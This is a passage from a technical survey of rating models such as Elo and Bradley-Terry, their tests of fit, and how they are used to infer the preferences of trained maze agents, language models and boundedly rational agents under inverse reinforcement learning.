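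Experiments on learned agents often produce dense data, because running thousands of games can take few resources. In Brown and Young's mazes, for example, each object appeared in 2,300 episodes per agent. Elo's success with sparse human data is therefore a poor reason to skip richer models when studying learned agents.

### What good predictions leave open

A low average loss means that the ratings predict well for the pairs that played. In most of the eight data sets, strong players tended to meet strong opponents, and in chess most games were between players of similar rank. Such data provide little evidence of how well the ratings would predict a match between a strong player and a weak one.

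Elo can also have low loss and still rank players in the wrong order when the schedule is uneven. In an example by Tang and colleagues, the win rates of five players, A to E, satisfy strong stochastic transitivity in that order. The only games are A against B, B against D, D against E and C against E. B beats D 70% of the time, D beats E 51% and C beats E 99%. With unlimited data from these games, Elo rates C 644 points above B, although B would beat C 60% of the time.

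Confidence intervals did not reveal the error. When Tang and colleagues simulated 10,000 games on this schedule and resampled them 100 times, the intervals for B and C were far apart but in the wrong order.

A set number of matches doesn't guarantee a reliable Elo rating either. In *Elo Ratings and the Sports Model*, Aldous used simulations to cast doubt on the common rule that 30 matches are enough, and noted how little basic research exists on the accuracy of such ratings.

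### Tests on the comparison graph

The model's fit also can't be tested on the five-player schedule. The schedule's comparison graph, which has a line between each pair that played, has no loops, so some set of scores fits every win rate exactly.

Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, developed tests that measure the mismatch around loops. They work with numerical results, such as winning margins, and add up

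n(i,j) × (average result of i against j − fitted gap between i and j)²

over all pairs that played. A large total means that the gaps do not add up. In a simulation with 30 competitors, 10 comparisons per pair and two planted cycles, the test detected the problem 82% of the time. The classical test of Kendall and Smith, which counts cycles among trios, detected it only 8% of the time, barely more than the 5% expected from chance alone. The older test records only which side won more often in each pair, so it discards the margins.

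The new test has less power when some pairs are compared much more often than others. In one simulation, the planted cycle involved frequently compared pairs, and most other pairs had very few comparisons. The test's power was 11% with all pairs included and 68% when Singh and Davidov included only pairs with at least 10 comparisons.

The test rejected additivity in all nine NBA seasons examined, with a p-value of 0.045 in 2023–24 and below 0.001 in the rest. The teams in cycles changed from year to year. About 51% of them were in a cycle again the next season, compared with 39% of the other teams. Some of the misfit may come from home advantage, which the fitted equation leaves out.

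For wins and losses, Singh and Davidov only sketch a version of the test, which they call not fully satisfactory because it ignores the fact that each result is binary. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) treats the Bradley-Terry case directly. It defines the distance between a set of win probabilities and the nearest Bradley-Terry model, and establishes, up to constant factors, how large that distance must be for a test to detect it.

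### Loosening the equation

We can't tell from a rejection alone why the model failed. One way to find out is to relax one assumption at a time and see whether held-out predictions improve.

*Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) keeps one score per competitor but learns the curve from the data instead of assuming it is logistic. The method starts with an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit and sorts the pairs by rating gap. Wherever the win rate falls as the gap grows, it merges neighbouring groups of pairs and gives them their average win rate. For example, if equally weighted pairs with gaps of 50, 100 and 150 points have win rates of 55%, 65% and 60%, the last two both become 62.5%. The method then refits the scores to the new curve, and can repeat both steps.

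The learned curve can have flat stretches, so the predicted win rate between two competitors with different scores may be exactly 50%. Yamasaki treats this as an advantage when the data are too sparse to rank them. The curve can also reach 0% or 100%, and log loss becomes infinite if a competitor given a 0% chance wins even once, so Yamasaki uses squared error in the main experiments. Too many rounds of refitting overfit the data, so Yamasaki chooses the number of rounds by cross-validation.

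On football and baseball results, the isotonic model predicted better than the logistic model when there was little training data. On tennis results, where only 2,522 of 104,196 possible pairs had met, it predicted better over a wider range of training sizes. Yamasaki's simulations suggest that gains on small data sets come from less overfitting rather than a better curve. The isotonic model still can't represent a cycle, so if it fits a large data set no better than the logistic model does, the curve is probably not the problem.

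The model may also fail the test because it leaves out a condition that affects results. In *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates*, Yan (2025) simulated contests in which the same side of each pair always had an advantage. When the fitted model had no term for that advantage, its errors did not shrink as the number of competitors grew. An evaluator should therefore rule out the effects of move order, time limits and similar conditions before concluding that strength is cyclic.

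### What to report beside a rating

The most useful addition is a table of wins, losses and draws for every pair, along with the rule that chose the matches. The table shows whether the schedule contains loops and how much evidence supports each gap in scores. For 40 agents, it has only 780 rows.

An evaluator should also report log loss on held-out games and compare it with the loss from always predicting 50%, from using each pair's past win rate, and from at least one richer model. To test predictions for unseen pairs, the evaluator should hold out whole pairs, so those pairs will have no past win rates to use as a benchmark. If the results are divergences from observed frequencies, the evaluator should also report the noise floor, which is the divergence expected from sampling error alone.

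A report of a test of fit should give the p-value, the degrees of freedom and the misfit in log loss per game, because the p-value depends on both the size of the error and the amount of data. It should also name the pairs of agents with the largest errors, since a reader may be choosing between the two agents in one of those pairs.

If the model fails, the scores can still summarise the results, but the evaluator must define what they summarise. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) defines them as the scores whose differences best fit the true log-odds by squared error, with every pair weighted equally. These scores are the rating part of the Hodge split, so they do not depend on the schedule.

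## Can a trained agent's preferences be written as scores that are linear in features?

The objects that an agent chooses between have features such as colour and shape, and a linear value function computes each object's score from them. Every feature has a weight, and an object's value is the sum of the weights of the features it has:

v(red cross) = w(red) + w(cross)

The 24 objects in Brown and Young's mazes came in four colours and six shapes. Scoring each object separately takes 24 numbers, while a linear value function takes ten weights, one for each colour and shape. The linear function also predicts the value of objects the agent has never encountered. If a red cross is worth 3, a red ring 1 and a blue ring 0, then a blue cross must be worth 2, because changing a ring to a cross adds 2 whatever the colour.

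The saving comes with a restriction. For any two colours and any two shapes,

v(red cross) + v(blue ring) = v(red ring) + v(blue cross)

because both sides add up the same four weights. Among 24 objects, 15 independent equations of this kind must hold. An agent that pursues red crosses and blue rings but avoids blue crosses and red rings breaks them, since the left side is high and the right side is low. If the agent gives the first two objects a value of 2 and the others −2, the best linear approximation gives all four a value of 0 and predicts a coin flip for every pair. A Bradley-Terry model with four free scores describes the same agent exactly, so an agent can be Boltzmann-rational without having linear values.

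Interaction terms remove the restriction. An interaction term is an extra weight that counts only when an object has both of two features, such as red and cross. With a term for each of the 24 combinations of colour and shape, the function can produce any 24 values, but it then needs at least as many weights as there are values and cannot predict the values of new combinations. Including terms only for the few combinations that matter would be a compromise.

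Whether values are linear also depends on which features are used. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that writing rewards as a weighted sum of features is "not restrictive" if the features can be anything, since the reward itself could be one of them. So the claim that an agent has linear values can be tested only if the experimenter fixes the features in advance.

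### Training and testing the maze agents

Each agent was an image-processing network with 4.8 million parameters that took a small picture of its maze as input. Brown and Young trained it with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, in randomly generated 8×8 mazes. The agent received 1 point for reaching the goal object and lost 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it.

Twelve agents each learned to reach a different goal object, covering every combination of three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). Brown and Young then trained copies of each agent on a second goal, which could be any of the eight red or black objects, giving 96 two-stage agents. They also trained further agents in mazes that held a distractor, an object that had no effect on rewards, which brought the total to 298.

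The two-object test mazes added a new colour, green, and two new shapes. Every agent played 100 episodes for each of the 276 pairs, for a total of 27,600 episodes.

Brown and Young included episodes in which the agent reached neither object by treating "neither" as a competitor with its own score. They split each three-way result into three pairwise comparisons by leaving out one outcome at a time. If an agent reaches the cross in 60 episodes, the ring in 30 and neither in 10, the cross beats the ring 67% of the time and "neither" 86% of the time, and the ring beats "neither" 75% of the time. Brown and Young fixed the score of "neither" at zero, so an object's score also measures how reliably the agent pursues it. Scores were negative on average because the agents ignored most objects.

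The scores were fitted to three quarters of each agent's pairs and predicted the favoured object in the held-out pairs with 89.73% accuracy. The Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, was 0.034, compared with 0.127 for predicting 50% every time. The average error was 9 percentage points, but the square root of the Brier score was 18 points, which suggests that most predictions were close and a minority were far off.

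### Salient features and early goals

Brown and Young measured how much an agent valued a feature by averaging its scores for all objects with that feature. Shape usually influenced choices more than colour. The agent trained on red crosses preferred crosses to red objects, but the agent trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Crosses had the strongest influence of any feature and black the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

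Agents kept preferences from their first goal after training on a second. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. Across the two-stage agents, a feature present only in the first goal scored much higher than it did in otherwise similar agents whose first goal had a different feature.

When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage of training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and taught it less about the new one. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses valued red more than before, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did. This is probably because an agent that already pursues red objects can collect the new reward without learning about crosses. In some of these runs, the reward did not drop when the goal changed. The order of the two goals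 could therefore affect an agent's final preferences considerably when the goals shared a feature, but it had little effect otherwise.

These averages can hide interactions between features. For the agent that pursues only red crosses and blue rings among the four objects, the averages for red, blue, cross and ring are all equal.

### The cost of each assumption

Brown and Young also fitted scores directly to each agent's choices and measured how far the predicted probabilities of the three outcomes were from the observed frequencies, using the average Kullback-Leibler divergence as the loss.

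| Predictions | Numbers fitted | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chance for all three outcomes | 0 | 0.3679 |
| Linear scores for each agent | 2,980 | 0.1247 |
| Free scores for each agent | 7,152 | 0.0921 |
| True probabilities (noise floor) | — | about 0.01 |

Requiring the scores to be linear in features raises the loss by 0.033. Overfitting from the extra free scores would explain only about 0.0003 of this, so nearly all of the increase arises because linear scores fit the preferences less well. Linear scores still achieve 88% of the improvement that free scores make over uniform guessing.

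Even with free scores, the logistic form leaves the loss 0.082 above the noise floor, which is two and a half times the loss added by linearity. A model that predicted 69% for a coin flip would have roughly the same error. As a likelihood-ratio statistic, this excess loss averages about 5,100 per agent, compared with about 530 for a correct model. The logistic model therefore clearly fails a test of fit to the maze agents' choices, although one list of scores per agent removes three quarters of the loss from uniform guessing.

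Part of the unexplained error probably concerns whether the agent reaches any object. The three-outcome divergence is the divergence for whether the agent reaches an object plus the divergence for which object it reaches, with the second weighted by how often it reaches one. On held-out pairs, the divergence for which object it reaches was 0.0511. This suggests that the weighted term makes up little more than half of the 0.0921 three-outcome divergence, although the two figures come from different fits.

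Splitting the three outcomes into pairs assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, so the odds of reaching the cross rather than neither object must not depend on what the other object is. Suppose an agent gets stuck in 10% of mazes whatever they contain. If it ignores the other object, it reaches the cross in 90% of mazes, and the odds of the cross over neither are 9 to 1. If it finds both objects equally attractive, it reaches each in 45% of mazes, and the odds fall to 4.5 to 1. Scores fitted to the first case predict that the agent will get stuck in only about 5% of mazes in the second.

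Accidental contact could also break additivity. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) placed an invisible object in a 5×5 maze and found that an agent stepped on it about 20% of the time on its way to the goal. An agent with an absolute preference would therefore reach its preferred object first only about 80% of the time. If it absolutely prefers A to B and B to C, the rate is 80% for all three pairs, but additivity requires 94% for A over C. The maximum rate may differ in Brown and Young's larger mazes, but any maximum below 100% causes the same problem.

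A small extension of the model allows for such a ceiling. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) adds lapses, occasional choices that do not depend on value, to the Boltzmann rule. If an agent picks at random between two options in 40% of trials, it never chooses either one more than 80% of the time. Fitting a lapse rate to the maze data would show how much of the 0.082 a ceiling can explain.

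### How strong is the evidence of coherence?

Brown and Young conclude from the 89.73% figure that the agents' preferences are approximately coherent, by which they mean Boltzmann-rational. But the figure excludes near-ties, pairs whose observed rates differed by less than 10 percentage points. Excluding them is reasonable because chance can easily decide which object leads, but they are also the hardest pairs to predict. If one pair in five were a near-tie and the scores predicted 60% of those correctly, the accuracy over all pairs would be 84%.

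The choice of pairs can change measured accuracy a lot. Brown and Young's model, which predicts preferences from training history, had a directional accuracy of 87.71% when they compared the rates of all three outcomes. The accuracy fell to 79.03% when they left out the "neither" episodes and rescaled the other two rates. Rescaling cannot change which object has the higher rate, so the drop must come from a change in which pairs count as near-ties. If an agent reaches one object in three episodes out of 100 and the other in one, the rates differ by 2 points before rescaling and by 50 points after it. The second calculation therefore includes many pairs in which only a few episodes determined which object had the higher rate.

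Directional accuracy also does not test additivity. In the example with a ceiling of 80%, the scores would predict every direction correctly even though no scores fit all three rates. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, applied a stricter standard, strong stochastic transitivity, to language models, but the 80–80–80 agent would pass it too. The losses are better evidence about the logistic form, and they are evidence against it.

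### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young's latent policy gradient model predicts an agent's preferences without fitting anything to that agent's choices. It describes each agent by ten hidden numbers, w, and computes an object's value as

v(object) = φ·Sw

where φ lists the object's features (1 if present, 0 if absent) and S is a matrix that all agents share. The hidden numbers begin at one common value. For each stage of training, the model adjusts them by gradient ascent to increase

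p + τ·h(p), where p = 1 / (1 + exp(−v(goal)))

Here p is the predicted probability of reaching the goal rather than neither, and h(p) is the entropy of those two outcomes. The entropy term keeps p below 1, which allows for imperfect agents. A second stage starts from the hidden numbers the first stage produced.

The matrix has 55 adjustable entries, so with τ and the common starting value the model has 57 parameters for all 298 agents. Its loss was 0.1513, only 0.027 above the loss from fitting linear scores to every agent separately. In cross-validation on held-out training histories, the loss was 0.1532. Parameters fitted only to single-goal agents also predicted the two-stage agents fairly well, with a loss of 0.1851 compared with 0.3776 for uniform guessing.

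Brown and Young changed one part of the model at a time to see what mattered:

| Version | Loss |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.1513 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.1534 |
| Adds interaction terms, without effects between features | 0.1605 |
| No effects between features | 0.1765 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.2041 |

An agent's earlier goals clearly matter, but on average their order adds very little. The version with interaction terms is best compared with the fourth row, because neither lets training on one feature change the value of another. In that comparison, interactions improved the three-outcome loss. But when Brown and Young considered only which object the agent reached, interactions raised the loss slightly, from 0.0823 to 0.0856. The results therefore don't settle whether interactions help to predict preferences from training.

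#### Training as projection

When no distractor is present, the gradient of the training objective with respect to w is

(1 − τ·v(goal))·p(1 − p)·Sᵀφ(goal)

Every factor except Sᵀφ(goal) is a single number, so training moves w along one fixed line until v(goal) = 1/τ. The values of w that satisfy this equation form a hyperplane, the equivalent of a flat surface in ten dimensions. Each stage projects w onto the hyperplane for its goal, which means it moves w to the nearest point on it. The fitted τ was 0.698, which gives the goal a value of 1.43 and an 81% chance of being reached rather than neither.

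The Kaczmarz method uses the same operation to solve a system of linear equations, projecting onto the solutions of one equation at a time. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2026) also connects such projections to forgetting in networks that learn tasks in sequence.

A simplified case shows how projection reproduces the observed effects. In this case, every feature is equally easy to learn, all weights start at zero, and each stage raises its goal's value to 2.

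| Training | Red | Cross | Ring | Value of red cross | Value of red ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Red ring | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

In the last row, a red ring is already worth 1 after the first stage, so the second stage only has to add 1 more, which it splits equally between red and ring. Red ends up with more weight than after either stage alone, and ring ends up with less than it would have without the first stage. Cross keeps its weight, and the agent ends up valuing its first goal above its second.

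If the second goal is a blue ring instead, projection makes all four weights 1. Blue crosses and red rings, which the agent was never rewarded for reaching in training, then have the same linear score as the two goals.

The matrix S allows some features to gain value faster than others. With the fitted matrix and w starting at zero, shape accounts for 67% of the goal's value after training on a red cross, but only 44% after training on a red diamond. These shares agree with the preferences of the two agents trained on those objects.

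### One network, one seed and objects made of parts

Brown and Young tested one network architecture and one training algorithm in one kind of maze, with at most two training stages. They attribute the greater influence of shape to the type of network, but an earlier maze study with convolutional networks found that colour had more influence. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The relative influence of shape and colour may therefore depend on details such as how the objects look at low resolution.

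Each agent also had only one random seed, the number that determines its initial weights and the mazes it trains on. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, varying only the seed. When these agents later chose between a green line and a yellow gem, many preferred the line and others the gem. In a separate set of 512 agents, some preferences appeared in only one agent.

Brown and Young argue that their many training combinations serve a similar purpose to repeated seeds. That is reasonable for averages over dozens of agents, but not for comparisons between two or three. For example, a different seed might change the preferences of the agent trained on red diamonds.

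The objects favour a linear model. Each has exactly one colour and one shape, so the experimenters knew the full list of features before they began. Brown and Young acknowledge that linear values may not suit goals that don't divide into parts this way.

### Linear scores for language models

Researchers have also fitted linear scores to language models' choices. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had language models choose between two drugs, policies or software products, each with a low, medium or high level of four attributes. Neither option was better on every attribute. A logistic model with one weight per attribute predicted 80.4% of held-out choices, ranging from about 65% for one language model to 89% for another. The logistic model also assumed that going from low to medium is worth as much as going from medium to high, which may not be true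 of a real agent's values.

The weights measure how much each feature influences choice, and a feature can have influence even when a buyer has no reason to value it. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, fitted a linear model to the choices AI shopping agents made among eight products on a web page. Moving a product from the bottom row to the top multiplied its odds of selection by 3.4 for Claude Sonnet 4 and by 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

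Other shopping experiments suggest that features interact. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) found that a lower price raised Llama 4 Maverick's chance of choosing a product by 30 percentage points when customer ratings could differ, and by 93 points when the ratings were equal. They infer that such agents compare ratings first and use price mainly to break ties.

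A linear model also predicts a larger price effect when ratings are equal, because the logistic curve is steepest at even odds. If all price gaps were the same size and all rating gaps were too, the effects Cherep and colleagues measured with unequal ratings would imply a price effect of about 62 points with equal ratings. They observed 93 points, but the experiment with equal ratings used different pairs of products, which may have had larger price gaps, so the difference is only moderate evidence of an interaction.

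A simpler check is whether adding more of a desirable property ever makes an agent choose an option less often. If the score gives that property a positive weight, this should never happen. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. The share of comparisons in which the choice rate never fell from one version to the next ranged from 25.3% for GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning to 74.3% for GPT-5.4 Mini with reasoning. One small dip counts as a failure, so these percentages don't measure how large the violations were.

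## What goes wrong when a biased agent is treated as Boltzmann-rational?

An agent that takes a small reward instead of a large one may prefer the small one, or it may have made a mistake. Under the Boltzmann rule, mistakes are random, and those that lose a lot of reward are rare. But people and trained agents also make errors that go in the same direction every time. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will count those errors as evidence of what the agent values.

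The problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's rewards from its behaviour. Most of the research concerns machines that learn what people want, but the same mathematics applies when the observed agent is a trained network.

### From single choices to behaviour over time

There are two common ways to extend the Boltzmann rule to an agent that acts over many steps. One applies it to each action:

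P(action a in state s) is proportional to exp(β·Q(s,a))

where Q(s,a) is the action-value of a, assuming that the agent acts optimally afterwards. The other applies it to whole trajectories, which are complete sequences of states and actions:

P(trajectory) is proportional to exp(β·total reward of the trajectory)

Suppose the left door leads straight to a reward of 1, while the right door leads to a further choice between a reward of 1 and no reward. With a beta of 1, the two rules give different chances that the agent takes the right door.

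| Rule | Chance of the right door |
|---|---|
| Each action, with optimal choices afterwards | 50% |
| Each action, with the agent's own mistakes afterwards | 43% |
| Whole trajectories | 58% |

In the first row, both doors are worth 1. In the second, the right door is worth only 0.73, because the agent will pick the better option behind it 73% of the time. In the third, the right door gains from having two trajectories behind it, even though one is worth nothing. An observer who applied the first rule to an agent that followed the third would infer that the right door was worth 0.31 more than the left.

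The trajectory rule also fits badly when outcomes depend partly on chance, because nobody can then fully choose their path. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats a demonstration as a series of choices between actions.

### Reward so far, future value or regret?

People often train reward models by comparing two short segments of behaviour. The usual assumption is that they compare partial return, the total reward within each segment. Knox and colleagues propose regret instead, which measures how far a segment falls short of optimal behaviour. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose the bootstrapped return, which adds the person's own estimate of future reward. If chance plays no part, the three scores are:

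| Statistic | Score of a segment |
|---|---|
| Partial return | Reward during the segment |
| Bootstrapped return | Reward during the segment + estimated future reward from its last state |
| Regret (with its sign reversed) | Reward during the segment + best possible future reward from its last state − best possible future reward from its first state |

Suppose every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. One segment moves two steps towards the goal, and another, from the same starting point, moves two steps away. Both have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts an even split. Their regrets are 0 and 4, so with a beta of 1 the regret model predicts that people will prefer the first segment 98% of the time.

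If people do judge segments by progress, an observer who assumes they judge by partial return has to infer that the squares near the goal are rewarding in themselves. Marklund and Van Roy make the same point about chess. A person may prefer sequences in which the opponent loses a queen, but only because this helps the person win, so the learned reward should be for winning alone.

Adding a constant to the reward for every step also doesn't change the choices that partial return predicts, because the constant cancels out when two segments have the same length. A penalty of 1 per step and a bonus of 1 per step therefore predict the same choices, but an agent trained on the bonus would avoid the goal for as long as possible. Knox and colleagues report that partial return performed catastrophically in their grid worlds unless they corrected for this.

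They also prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always identify a reward function with the right optimal behaviour, while comparisons based on partial return may not. In one example, a gamble has an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10, and the safe option returns 0. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. A person who always prefers the higher partial return ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so the prize can't be inferred from the ranking. In tests with people recruited online, the regret model predicted preferences better and led to better-aligned behaviour.

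But calculating regret requires knowing the best behaviour. Marklund and Van Roy imagine a person who wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left edge of a grid will reappear on the right, next to the treasure, and so prefers to see the robot walk left. An observer who uses the regret model with the correct map will infer a large reward on the left.

The bootstrapped return can attribute this preference to the person's estimate of the future instead. Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people with the same goal on a 5×5 grid, one of whom held the mistaken belief. Fitting rewards and future-value estimates together recovered the shared goal from either person's choices. The typical error fell to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, after about 15,000 comparisons. The simulated people chose by the same rule that the fit assumed, so the experiment doesn't show that real people choose this way. If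 they choose by regret and hold false beliefs, the bootstrapped model can fail too.

### The short-sighted agent

Suppose an agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. It can take a reward of 1 now or walk five steps to a reward of 8. But it plans badly and halves the value of a reward for every step of delay, so the distant reward counts as 8/32, or 0.25. With a beta of 4, its log-odds of taking the near reward are 4 × (1 − 0.25) = 3, so it takes that reward 95% of the time.

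Suppose an observer knows beta and the size of the near reward, but assumes that the agent values delayed rewards in full. If D is the distant reward, the observer solves 4 × (1 − D) = 3 and gets D = 0.25, which is 1/32 of the true value.

More data makes the wrong answer look more certain. The 95% interval for D runs from about 0.02 to 0.48 after 100 choices, and from 0.23 to 0.27 after 10,000. The model also fits these choices perfectly, so a test of fit would not detect a problem.

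Changing beta does not help. The agent takes the near reward more than half the time, so any positive beta gives a value below 1 for the distant reward.

The bias does show up if the experimenter varies the delay. When the large reward is only two steps away, it counts as 2, and the agent chooses it 98% of the time. The observer would now infer a value of 2 for the same reward that seemed to be worth 0.25. A model in which value shrinks by a constant factor per step can explain both results, with a factor of one half and a reward of 8. If beta is also unknown, the experimenter needs a third delay.

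### Simulated biases

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested how much such errors matter by simulating agents with known rewards. They started from the Bellman equation, which sets a state's value to the highest available sum of the next reward and the discounted value of the next state. They then changed one part of the equation to model each bias. The agents included ones that planned only a few steps ahead, overestimated their luck, were averse to losses, or cared only about the best moment of an experience.

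The main experiment used 20 randomly generated environments, each with ten states and two actions. The observer calculated the exact probability of each of 64 possible reward functions after watching 3, 15 or 30 steps. The measure was log loss, which is 4.16 for an observer who considers all 64 equally likely.

Treating a biased agent as Boltzmann-rational with a beta of 10 could give worse results than ignoring its behaviour. The choice of model mattered much more than the agent's type of bias. In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but misjudged its strength did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. Mixing up two kinds of short-sightedness also did less harm than leaving short-sightedness out of the model.

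Bias can even help an observer infer an agent's rewards, if the observer models the bias correctly. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their rewards, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about those rewards. Drivers who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, so watching them gave the observer about half the information needed to identify the reward function.

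Random mistakes can be informative for a similar reason. A perfect agent always chooses a reward of 2 over 1 and a reward of 10 over 1, but a Boltzmann-rational agent errs more often in the first choice because the rewards are closer. Its error rates therefore show how strongly it prefers each reward. These gains depend on knowing how the agent errs. Chan and colleagues knew this only because they had programmed the errors.

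### Fitting beta to a biased agent

An observer who can't model the bias can still measure how reliable the agent's choices are. Ghosal and colleagues did this in a calibration stage, estimating beta from the agent's choices as it pursued a known reward function. For the short-sighted agent, calibration with a known distant reward of 8 would give a best-fitting non-negative beta of zero. The observer would then learn nothing from the agent's choices, but would also avoid drawing a false conclusion from them.

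Their simulations used small grid worlds in which the colour of each square determined its reward. They calibrated beta on four known reward functions, with five pieces of feedback for each, then inferred an unknown reward function from five more. They compared the fitted beta with a default of 1 and with a perfect model of the agent's bias.

The fitted beta improved on the default for agents that were short-sighted or cared only about the best moment. It didn't help with agents that were too optimistic about chance events, because their best-fitting beta varied from one reward function to another. The fitted beta often still did much worse than the perfect model.

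Setting beta too low was safer than setting it too high. If an agent picks an option worth 1 less than the best one, the likelihood of that choice under the true rewards is at most exp(−β). That limit is 0.37 with a beta of 1 but 0.00005 with a beta of 10, so a single mistake can nearly rule out the true rewards. A low beta leaves the observer less certain, but if the agent never makes mistakes, the true reward function still fits its choices as well as any other.

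Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven people, who gave demonstrations with deliberately slippery controls and compared pairs of trajectories. Fitting beta improved inference from the demonstrations but made little difference for the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The method requires people to adopt a reward function on request, which Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge may be difficult outside the laboratory.

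### Habits instead of independent mistakes

Even with a lower beta, the Boltzmann rule treats each mistake as independent of the others. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe a commuter who has taken a longer route to work four days in a row. If the observer knows the rewards, the rule still predicts the shortest route on the fifth day, because earlier choices have no effect on the prediction. If the observer doesn't know the rewards, the rule implies that the commuter values something about the longer route.

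Laidlaw and Dragan apply the Boltzmann rule to policies instead. A policy specifies how the agent acts in every state, and its probability is proportional to exp(β·J), where J is the policy's expected total reward. The observer updates these probabilities after each action. Suppose the commuter has a usual route and takes it 90% of the time. The observer starts with odds of 4 to 1 that the usual route is the shorter one. After four days on the longer route, the odds are about 1,640 to 1 that the longer route is the usual one, so the observer predicts a 90% chance that the commuter will take it on the fifth day.

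The test used recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens, the ordinary Boltzmann model predicted people's next actions no better than random guessing. The policy version did nearly as well as a network trained on recordings of other human games, although it could adapt to the player only during the current game, which lasted under three minutes.

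The rewards in Overcooked were known, and Laidlaw and Dragan left inferring unknown rewards to future work. That is a harder problem, because a commuter who takes the longer route out of habit makes the same choices as one who likes it. An observer needs other evidence to tell them apart, such as what the commuter does when the shorter route is blocked or the longer one loses its view.

These simulations and human tests date from 2021 and 2022 and used small environments. Later work has relaxed other assumptions. In 2024, Marklund and Van Roy allowed for mistaken beliefs, and in 2026, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* allowed for an agent whose behaviour is still improving.

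### Which errors does the Boltzmann model tolerate?

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out exactly which errors in the assumed model of the agent are harmless when the observer has unlimited data. Their weaker standard requires the inferred reward function to have the same optimal policies as the true one. The Boltzmann model meets this standard if, in every state, the agent takes every action with nonzero probability and takes the best actions most often.

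An agent can meet the condition even if its choices don't follow a logistic curve. For example, an agent meets it by picking the better of two actions 60% of the time, regardless of how much better that action is. The observer would correctly infer the best action in every state but wrongly conclude that every choice mattered equally. The short-sighted agent fails the condition because it usually picks the worse action.

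The stricter standard requires the inferred rewards to rank all policies correctly, including bad ones. Under this standard, the Boltzmann model is robust only to a wrong beta. A model that assumes perfectly optimal choices isn't robust to any errors, even under the weaker standard.

No standard model is guaranteed to meet either criterion if the observer is wrong about the discount factor or about what actions do. The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of a reward for each step of delay. The proof for discounting uses extra rewards that cancel out along every path under one discount factor but not under another. An observer can't tell from behaviour whether such rewards are present, so one with the wrong discount factor may infer rewards with a different optimal policy. Skalse and Abate consider this surprising because researchers often choose the discount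 factor somewhat arbitrarily.

These results concern exact agreement, so they don't show how much damage a slightly wrong discount factor does. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) measured model error as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the agent's real choice probabilities and the assumed ones, and reward error as the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters.

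In the worst case, a tiny error in the model of the agent can produce a huge error in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues prove that, for continuous actions, this can happen with any data set. They construct an agent whose action probabilities are unusual at exactly the actions the observer happened to record. Real agents are unlikely to behave this way.

They also prove a more reassuring result. If the logarithm of each choice probability is strongly concave in the reward parameters, which means that it curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c, then

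average reward error ≤ (2/c) × average model error

Roughly, this condition is that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Many natural biases satisfy it, though Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task where it does not hold.

The guarantee is useful only when the model error is small, and for the short-sighted agent it is large. With the true reward of 8, the Boltzmann model assigns almost no probability to the near reward, but the agent takes it 95% of the time. The divergence is about 26, compared with 0.69 for predicting a coin flip when the choice is certain.

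Hong and colleagues also bound the model error that comes from a wrong discount factor, but their bound is loose. With four actions and rewards between −1 and 1, assuming a factor of 0.90 when the agent uses 0.85 gives a bound of about 27. Their experiments are more encouraging, because smaller model errors went with smaller reward errors in grid worlds and a lunar-landing game. The same was true when they built a model of human play from ten people's games, although those people often crashed because they misjudged gravity.

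### An agent that is still learning

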